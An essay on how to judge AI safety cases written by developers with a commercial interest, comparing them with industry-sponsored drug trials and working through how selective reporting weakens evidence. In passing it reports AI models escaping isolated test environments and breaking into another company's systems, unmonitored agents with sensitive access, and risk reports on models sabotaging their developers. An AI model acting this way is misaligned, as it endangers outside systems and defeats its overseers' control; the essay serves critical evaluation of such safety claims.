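# Judging AI safety cases written by developers with a commercial interest

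## Safety cases and what their authors stand to gain

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and with evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2025, developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write similar documents about their own products. They use them to decide whether to train a model further, give their staff access to it or sell it to the public. The developer usually earns money if readers accept its safety case, so a regulator or outside reviewer has to judge both the argument and the developer's interest in making it.

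Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that assurance had until then mostly meant following fixed design rules, and critics said this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the company shows otherwise.

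### Claims, evidence and argument

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* divides a safety case into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote the paper at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models.

Take an invented example. A company wants to offer a chat model, M, to anyone with an account on its website. Its main claim is that M will not enable a person without training in biology to make a dangerous pathogen. Under that sit three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

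- A filter blocks M's answers to dangerous questions. Outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get such an answer past it and failed.
- Every request from the public passes through the filter. An engineer checked the server logs.
- The company spots and bans people who keep trying. It has a record of past bans.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these to the main claim: if the filter works, and the public can reach M only through it, an untrained person gets no usable help. Buhl, Sett and colleagues say the company should also state the scope, or the conditions under which the argument holds. M's safety case would not cover a version that people could download and run without the filter.

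A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. It may contradict a claim, as when a user publishes a dangerous answer that M gave through the website. It may concern the evidence, as when the testers spent 150 of their 200 hours on an older filter. Even if the claim and the evidence both stand, the step between them may fail. For example, if the testers wrote only in English, their failure to get a dangerous answer shows little about requests in other languages. The company's profit is a reason to look for defeaters, but it isn't a defeater itself because it doesn't identify a particular step that might be wrong.

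A claim in a safety case is load-bearing if its failure would change the verdict. M's safety case is weaker but survives if the company is slow to ban people, whereas it fails if some requests bypass the filter, however well the filter did in testing. Something close to this has happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of chats in its headline.

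### Who writes them, and for which decisions

Anthropic published its first full attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own goals in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and they put the risk at very low but not negligible. They called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that the company had reached a risk level set in advance, whereas they were describing the level they found. The two kinds of document serve much the same purpose for a reader. The pilot was practice for a case that Anthropic's internal rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would require once a model passed a certain capability threshold.

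Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about sabotage in numbered claims, starting with what to expect given experience with earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. The Next Web reported that by August the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after that model's launch, so the public could not dispute the argument before the release.

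OpenAI took up safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after one of its research models escaped its isolated test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, described the procedure. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and makes a new estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

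On 18 November OpenAI described the whole path from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model moves from research to use by staff and then to outside customers, and that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

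Buhl and colleagues describe a typical process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. AI developers have so far kept most of this process within the company, so the writer, the first reviewer and the person who decides commonly have the same employer. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders do have a part, as when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot alongside an internal team.

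### What a favourable verdict is worth

A finished model earns nothing from customers until its release, and rivals keep working in the meantime. A safety case that passes review spares the developer a delay. OpenAI's pauses give some idea of what a developer loses when a safety judgement is unfavourable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened safeguards. 日本時事新聞 recounts that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent reached an outside chatbot through a fault in its isolation. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has described such a pause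 as a competitive cost and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

Investors can shape safety commitments well before anyone writes a safety case. Tech Brew, drawing on the New Yorker's reporting, reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with and assist any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The account rests partly on the notes of Amodei, who now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but it illustrates how a company can trade away a safety commitment when it needs capital.

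A public share offering increases the developer's financial interest in a favourable verdict, because an adverse finding about its main product in the months beforehand could lower the share price. Technology companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the person who drafts a safety case and the colleague who writes the dissent may both have savings that depend on the verdict. This can affect their judgment even if nobody pressures them.

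Money also affects how hard a company looks for dangerous behaviour in its models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts the 2024 departure of Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on keeping smarter-than-human AI safe. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A short search tends to find less than a long one, and a company can truthfully write "we found no dangerous behaviour" after either.

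### Interests that pull the other way

Developers also have reasons to be careful, including liability. Buhl and colleagues point out that after an accident, a regulator could use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent. If the developer had confidently made a claim it had reason to doubt, that would count against it. The risk of liability should discourage false statements, though it may also encourage vague ones.

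Reputation also matters, at least for failures that outsiders can see. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation, and OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". Staff who fear the technology can resign and speak out. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024 and wrote that no frontier lab was ready. OpenAI has since tried to make career incentives favor safety too. It reportedly now counts safety in performance reviews and holds the senior leader of a training run directly responsible for the run's safety case.

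These pressures are probably weaker than the commercial ones for most decisions. Revenue arrives soon after release, while a lawsuit or a disaster is distant and uncertain, and people outside the company would bear most of the loss in a catastrophe. But the pressures do have some effect. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its own risk rating and admitted the lapse with its filters. The headings of thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, point to more admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The August report also describes the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. A reader should not give the admissions and the description of benefits equal weight just because they appear in the same report.

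### Whether alarm pays too

Some critics believe developers profit from sounding frightened. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory government testing of advanced models and for powers to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made the first accusation at length. It compared the proposal to drug companies designing an approval process for generic medicines so costly that no generic could reach the market, and said AI companies could use stated safety concerns to shut out competitors in the same way.

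The objection has force, but it concerns different claims from those at the centre of a safety case. Suppose M's developer writes that models of M's kind may soon help people to build weapons. Readers who believe this may support testing rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small one, and customers may conclude that M is powerful. Any commercial bias would therefore lead the developer to overstate the danger. When the developer adds that M's filter stops such help, the same bias would lead it to overstate M's safety. Both claims fit a sales pitch that the technology is dangerous and this company handles it well. A developer's alarm about AI in general is therefore no evidence that it is candid about a particular product.

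A low score on a test of hacking skill helps a developer argue that a model is too weak to do harm, while a high score helps sell the same model to security firms. The reader therefore has to ask what the developer is using the score for in that document. An admission that filters were off for eleven months is more credible because it is much harder to explain as advertising than a test score is, although a few such admissions can also make the rest of a report look more trustworthy than it is.

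### Fraud, advocacy and honest bias

A safety case can lean in its author's favour without anyone lying. Fraud means stating what one knows to be false or concealing what one has a duty to disclose. M's developer would commit fraud by reporting 200 hours of testing when there were 20, or by deleting the session in which a tester succeeded. Deliberate advocacy, like a barrister's for a client, can consist entirely of true statements. The developer picks the strongest tests for the summary, leaves the awkward one for an appendix, and writes "no evidence of" where "we did not examine" would be more exact.

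Confirmation bias can distort a safety case without anyone intending it. Suppose developers sincerely believe that their model is safe. When a test suggests danger, they suspect a bug, investigate and often find one, but they accept results that suggest safety without looking further. Each decision is defensible, yet the errors that survive mostly favour release. The inquiry into the fatal loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found this attitude behind the aircraft's safety case, whose authors had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe.

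Fraud, advocacy and confirmation bias need different remedies. Original logs can expose fraud. To counter advocacy, a reviewer needs the full list of tests, including those the authors left out. Confirmation bias may remain even when the logs are genuine and the list is complete, so someone also has to challenge the results that nobody wanted to question. OpenAI's dissent report and the internal review of Anthropic's pilot are attempts to do this. An author's evident honesty should reassure a reader about fraud but hardly at all about confirmation bias, which is likely to be the more common problem among researchers who chose to work on safety.

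### Why the developer writes it anyway

Developers usually write their own safety cases, though having someone else do it would be an obvious remedy for the conflict of interest. Buhl and colleagues give several reasons for this. Developers have more information about a model and have it earlier, and some of what their engineers know is hard to write down. AI expertise is also concentrated in the same few companies. Finally, a developer that must argue for its own safety measures is responsible for finding adequate ones and defending them. If a regulator dictates the measures instead, the regulator has to work out which ones suffice, and the company has little reason to go beyond them.

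Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement has drawbacks. Judging a safety case is partly subjective, so a poor one may pass, and a regulator that relies on companies for its knowledge may never build up its own. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners think they do. The difficulty is greater for AI. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, or how to quantify confidence in its arguments.

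An outside author would avoid few of these problems, because they would still depend on the developer for the model, the test records and the staff who could explain them. They would also bear no responsibility for the product. For most frontier models, the developer's document will remain the fullest account available, and a reader who rejected it as biased would have little else to judge by.

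## How far sponsorship shifts results: evidence from drug trials

Nobody has measured how far commercial interest shifts the evidence in AI safety cases, which are still few and differ greatly from one another. Medicine has the best measurements of a similar problem. Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials (Oostrom, 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*), and a good result helps them win approval and sell the drug. Governments and universities also run trials, so researchers can compare those with the trials that companies fund.

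### The size of the gap

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was published by Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, puts the number of trials behind the review at more than 8,000. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that its product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in the product's favour (1.19 to 1.51).

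Lundh's team also looked for the cause in the usual signs of a poor trial, such as staff being able to foresee which patient would get the drug, a lack of blinding (patients or doctors knowing who is taking the drug), and too many patients dropping out. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding. A sponsored trial could therefore pass the standard checks and still produce a result that leaned towards the sponsor. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

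Industry sponsorship biases drug trial results enough to matter, but usually not enough to reverse the conclusion. In *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021) recalculated Cochrane meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, without the trials that had industry funding or authors with industry ties. About 13% of the conclusions on effectiveness reversed, mostly from a statistically significant effect to no significant effect. That figure probably overstates the influence of money, because removing any large group of trials leaves fewer patients and makes a real effect harder to detect.

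### Do companies simply back better drugs?

One innocent explanation for the Cochrane figures is that companies pay to test drugs they expect to work and can afford to run the trials well. Sponsored trials would then have better results because the drugs were better.

Oostrom tested whether sponsorship shifts results by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials against Prozac, which belonged to Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three that had other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved, and was 73% more likely to appear the best treatment.

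The innocent explanation is partly right. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, but also test them against weaker competitors. Both practices widen the gap in a simple comparison like Cochrane's, but neither can explain a gap that remains between trials of the same two drugs.

Better-run trials don't seem to explain the gap either. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials were much alike in size, length, dose and how ill the patients were, and adjusting for such features barely changed the estimate. The gap was also wider when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other (83%) than when the comparison included unsponsored trials (39%). Two drug companies should be about equally able to run a good trial, but they want different drugs to win.

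Some doubt remains because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies tend to test a drug early in its life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval, and adjusting for this shrinks the effect by about a fifth. The outcomes were also doctors' ratings of mood and behaviour, which leave more room for judgement than a count of deaths. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, Oostrom's estimate is the best available answer to the claim that sponsors merely choose well. Oostrom calculates that properly discounting sponsored results would be associated with about 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs, unless regulators and doctors already do so, as some physicians appear to.

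### What the regulator knew and the journals left out

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plan for each trial before it begins. The company therefore can't easily hide a trial from the FDA, whatever it sends to journals. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles. Psychiatric News reported most of the counts in this table:

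| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas FDA reviewers had seen positive results in 38 of 74 (51%). The drugs worked better than placebo on average, even in the FDA's data, but the benefit reported in journals was 32% larger. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%, according to Medical News Today.

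That range makes a standard correction hard to apply. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, but 67% of bupropion trials did not. Marking down both drugs by the average would correct fluoxetine too much and bupropion too little.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that companies were responsible. Sponsored treatments that did well were much more likely to be published than those that did badly. The link between results and publication was weak for unsponsored treatments, although the researchers testing them faced the same journals.

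### The routes from sponsor to result

A company can influence a trial before any patients enrol, by choosing what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind may not show whether a rival's drug is better.

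The choice of patients and dose also matters, as Oostrom illustrates with a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. An unsponsored review found in 1996 that the herb helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found no effect in major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates didn't expect it to help them. The trial's researchers had themselves criticised the earlier research for comparing the herb with too low a dose of antidepressant, since a low dose of a competing drug makes the drug being tested look better.

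Researchers usually measure several outcomes and are supposed to name the main one in advance. If that one disappoints, another may look better. This happened in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents, funded by the drug's manufacturer. *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that the published article relied on outcomes different from those in the trial's plan. Earlier critics, cited in The Hospitalist, said the article added new measures and blurred the line between main and secondary ones.

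Even when the outcome measure is fixed, a company can still choose how to analyze the data. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, an update of the 2008 study with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe two trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. The company had planned to use the last recorded score of each patient who dropped out. The journal article instead combined the two trials, used a statistical model to handle the missing scores, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner's team combined the trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance. Both methods are respectable, and many statisticians prefer the statistical model, but a company free to choose between them can report whichever gives the better result.

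A company can also leave a trial unpublished. The FDA's files on vilazodone, another antidepressant, contain five negative trials that never appeared in journals and two positive ones that did. Oostrom estimated how much of the sponsorship effect comes from missing trials. Adding one copy of each unpublished trial that researchers had found reduced the effect by 20%. Nobody knows how many more exist, and other assumptions about their number gave reductions of about 50% and about 90%. The features of trial design that Oostrom could observe explained about 4% of the effect, with a wide margin of error. Non-publication is probably the main way sponsorship shifts results for these drugs, but the higher estimates depend heavily on guesses about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

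Finally, authors can describe a result more favorably than the data justify. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, cite a survey in which the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice were about five times as high in trials with for-profit funding. According to Zhang and colleagues, that difference persisted after adjustment for how well the drug had performed.

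Jørgensen's own study is a closer parallel to safety cases, because a meta-analysis is also an argument built from evidence that its author selected. Only one of ten industry-supported meta-analyses avoided bias in choosing which studies to include, compared with 12 of 18 that had nonprofit support or no support. Two of the ten used only studies that the sponsoring company had provided. The industry-supported meta-analyses also recommended the new drug without reservation more often (40% compared with 22%), but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance.

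### Who holds the data

Journal readers see few of these choices, and the company is usually in a position to make them. The Lancet requires authors to submit the trial's protocol, or advance plan, with the article. In *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) compared the protocols and articles for 69 industry-sponsored trials that the journal published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data independently in one trial and analysed them independently in two. In 40, the sponsor or a contractor did the analysis without academic involvement. The sponsor had influence over the publication in 64, as a co-author or through a right to approve, review or comment on the paper.

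The person who enters a trial's data may decide what to call an event. Lundh and colleagues point to antidepressant trials that recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability" or "hospital admission". They also mention heart attacks missing from the report of a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). An academic author who checks only the company's finished tables would probably miss both problems.

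Lundh and colleagues examined 12 trials that had company funding but appeared to be independent. In eight of them, the sponsor seemed to have written the protocol, could stop the trial early, had imposed confidentiality or had a say in the manuscript. In four, the article stated that the sponsor had played no part in the writing, although the protocol gave it a role in the writing. A published statement that a trial was independent is therefore weak evidence, and the protocol or the contract is a better source.

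### Registering trials in advance

One remedy for hidden trials and switched outcomes is to make researchers announce their trials and planned outcomes beforehand. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005 many leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when none of the researchers had registered their trials in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when all of them had registered, only 2 of 25 trials found one. Yet 12 of those 25 found a benefit on some other measure related to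 heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have fallen only slightly.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one, a switch from placebos to tougher comparison drugs, since the share of trials using a placebo stayed about the same. A shortage of effective new heart drugs is harder to rule out. The study also provides little evidence about sponsorship. Kaplan and Irvin found no link between company support and favourable results, but many older papers didn't disclose such support and 23 of the 25 newer trials had some, so there was little to compare. The study suggests that publicly funded scientists also pick outcomes that make their results look good when they can.

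Oostrom's evidence bears more directly on companies. The sponsorship effect was smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, and smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Turner and colleagues' 2022 update found a similar improvement in 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale, and had almost disappeared for the two most recent drugs. The true benefit of the newer drugs was 0.24 on the same scale.

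Registration has not solved the problem. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that only 52% of published trials were on a register by 2015, up from 25% in 2005. A 2007 US law also requires companies to report results, but Turner and colleagues note that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. They favour a stronger arrangement, the "registered report", in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offer this, though major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

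### Going back to the raw data

The FDA goes further than a register because its statisticians commonly receive data on individual patients and can rerun the company's analysis or run the one it originally promised. This is a large part of why the FDA's verdicts on antidepressants were much less favorable than those in the journals. But the verdicts sat in approval files that few doctors read, and the FDA says much less about trials that companies run after approval. A full record also doesn't determine whether the FDA approves a drug. It approved vilazodone in 2011 after seeing the five negative trials.

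Study 329 shows what outsiders can find in raw data and how long it can take them to get it. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, funded the trial, in which 275 adolescents with depression received paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug) or a placebo. A 2001 article presented paroxetine as safe and effective. The BMJ reports that a writer paid by the company drafted the article, and that the FDA called the study a "failed trial" because neither drug had worked better than the placebo. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over its handling of data from such trials.

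In 2015 an independent team, Le Noury and colleagues, published its own analysis, *Restoring Study 329*. It found that depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jon Jureidini, a member of the team, told IFLScience that 11 patients on paroxetine had shown suicidal or self-harming behaviour, against one on placebo. To find some of these cases, the team had to check the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient rather than rely on the company's summary tables. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* notes that the team obtained the forms for only 34% of participants, and that some suicidal episodes had been recorded as "mood lability".

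The re-analysts also had to judge how to classify events, and not all of them were free of interests. Jureidini disclosed that he had done paid work for a law firm in a class action over the study. Their version was more credible because they followed the original plan and others could check their coding against the same records. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached a formal warning to the original article more than 20 years after publication, by which time other papers had cited it 451 times.

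### What carries over to AI

The ways sponsors can shift drug trial results apply more readily to AI safety cases than the measured sizes of those shifts do. The developer of M, the invented chat model, could hire unskilled testers, change its definition of a dangerous answer after seeing the results, or leave out a round of testing that went badly. A reader of M's safety case is also worse placed than Turner was, because no regulator holds a full list of the tests that AI developers run. As with sponsored drug trials, the reported tests may be well conducted but still give too favourable a picture because others were left out.

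The risk ratio of 1.27 does not apply to AI safety cases. It comes from thousands of trials that asked similar questions, with a large group of independent trials for comparison. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, they use different tests, and outside testers often depend on the developer for access. Models also change between tests. Effexor was the same molecule in all 17 of its trials against Prozac, so a different result under a different sponsor was some evidence of bias. If M's developer finds no dangerous answers in March and an outside team finds several in May, the developer may have retrained M or replaced its filter in between. Unless both tested the same version, their disagreement is weak evidence of bias.

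Drug research is also least informative about harm, which is what the most important claims in a safety case concern. Most of the evidence is about whether a drug works. Cochrane could pool only four papers on harms, and its estimate was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made any difference. Drug companies also have a commercial reason to run sensitive trials, because a careless trial tends to miss a real benefit, whereas an AI developer benefits if a careless search finds less dangerous behaviour. The high quality ratings of sponsored drug trials are therefore no reason to expect the same quality from AI safety tests.

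Repeating a test is far easier in AI than in drug research. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million. An outside team could repeat many of the developer's tests on M within days if it had the original test questions and access to the version the developer tested.

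## Calculating how much to discount a favourable report

The ratios from drug trials don't apply to AI, so a reader has to work out the discount from the safety case itself. The discount depends on how likely the developer was to produce a favourable report even if the system is unsafe. The more ways the developer had to do that, the weaker the report is as evidence of safety.

### From a test result to a probability

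Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Take a reader who thinks that M, the invented chat model, is as likely to be safe as unsafe. That is a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if M is safe than if it is unsafe:

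odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90/20, or 4.5. If the reader starts at even odds that the model is safe, a pass raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 10/80, or 1/8, and would lower the probability to 11%.

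The result depends heavily on the starting probability, called the prior. A reader who began at 10% would reach only 33% after the pass, while one who began at 90% would reach 98%. But readers who disagree about M can still agree that the pass multiplies everyone's odds by 4.5, so a reviewer should state this ratio as well as a verdict.

The pass rate for unsafe models usually matters more than the rate for safe models. Raising the safe model's rate from 90% to 100% increases the ratio only from 4.5 to 5, whereas cutting the unsafe model's rate from 20% to 10% doubles it to 9. If a safety case reports a pass without estimating how often an unsafe model would pass, the reader has to guess the more important number. One way to estimate it is to run the same test on a model deliberately trained to be dangerous.

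### Five tries and one report

The ratio of 4.5 assumes that the developer fixed one test in advance and would have reported either result. Suppose instead that the developer can try five versions of the test, with different questions, and truthfully report that M passed if it passes any of them. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe model has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, so it passes at least once 67% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.5, and the reader who started at 50% should stop at 60%.

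| Versions the developer could try | Unsafe model passes at least one | Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

These figures assume the five results are independent. If the versions were nearly identical, M would tend to pass all of them or fail all of them, and the ratio would stay closer to 4.5.

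Running five tests would be fine if the developer published all the results. Five passes would then give a ratio of more than 1,800 to 1 in favour of safety, and one pass with four fails would give about 900 to 1 against it. A reader who sees only "M passed" can't tell which of these happened.

The reader usually doesn't know how many versions the developer tried, but can weigh the possibilities. Suppose one version and five are equally likely. A reported pass then has a probability of 95% if M is safe (midway between 90% and 100%) and 44% if it is unsafe (midway between 20% and 67%). The ratio is 2.2, which raises the reader's probability that M is safe from 50% to 69%. Averaging the separate ratios for one version and five would instead give 3.0, which is too high.

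The same method works for a vaguer suspicion. A reader might see a 20% chance that the report would have been favourable whatever M was like, perhaps because the testers were unskilled or staff explained away every bad result. The ratio of a pass then falls from 4.5 to 2.6. Even if the test were otherwise perfect, an unsafe model would still get a favourable report 20% of the time, so the ratio could never exceed 5. Ten more tests from the same team would not raise that limit if the same fault could affect all of them. An outside check that rules out the fault would then help more than further reports from the developer.

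### Private tries on a public leaderboard

AI companies have been able to choose among several results. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the conference version of the paper, the model Meta then made public took second place.

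To test how much luck could affect a score, Singh's team entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level.

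The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Arena's analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues ran simulations that suggested larger gains, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

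New votes shrink the gain because nobody selected the model for doing well on them. Arena still lets companies test several versions privately, but its policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to mark such a model's score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. Fresh votes don't help if the company entered a different model from the one it released. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A safety reviewer likewise needs a fresh test, run on the version that people will use.

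Safety tests leave at least as much room for choice as leaderboards that measure popularity. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that switching the same questions between multiple choice and open answers typically changed leading models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. In that study, identifying refusals by keyword instead of having another model judge the answers would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A developer can also report only tests run with the safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that this makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

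Registering the method in advance would remove most of this freedom, but Gringras calls the practice virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a strict form of it for research that uses language models as a tool. The researcher commits to a method and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can adjust the method to suit that model.

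### How to read silence

A developer that hides bad results risks readers noticing the gap. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheap to own over its lifetime. A sensible buyer wonders why there is no chart for some other cost. In 1981, Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, each showed that under certain conditions such suspicion forces every seller to reveal everything.

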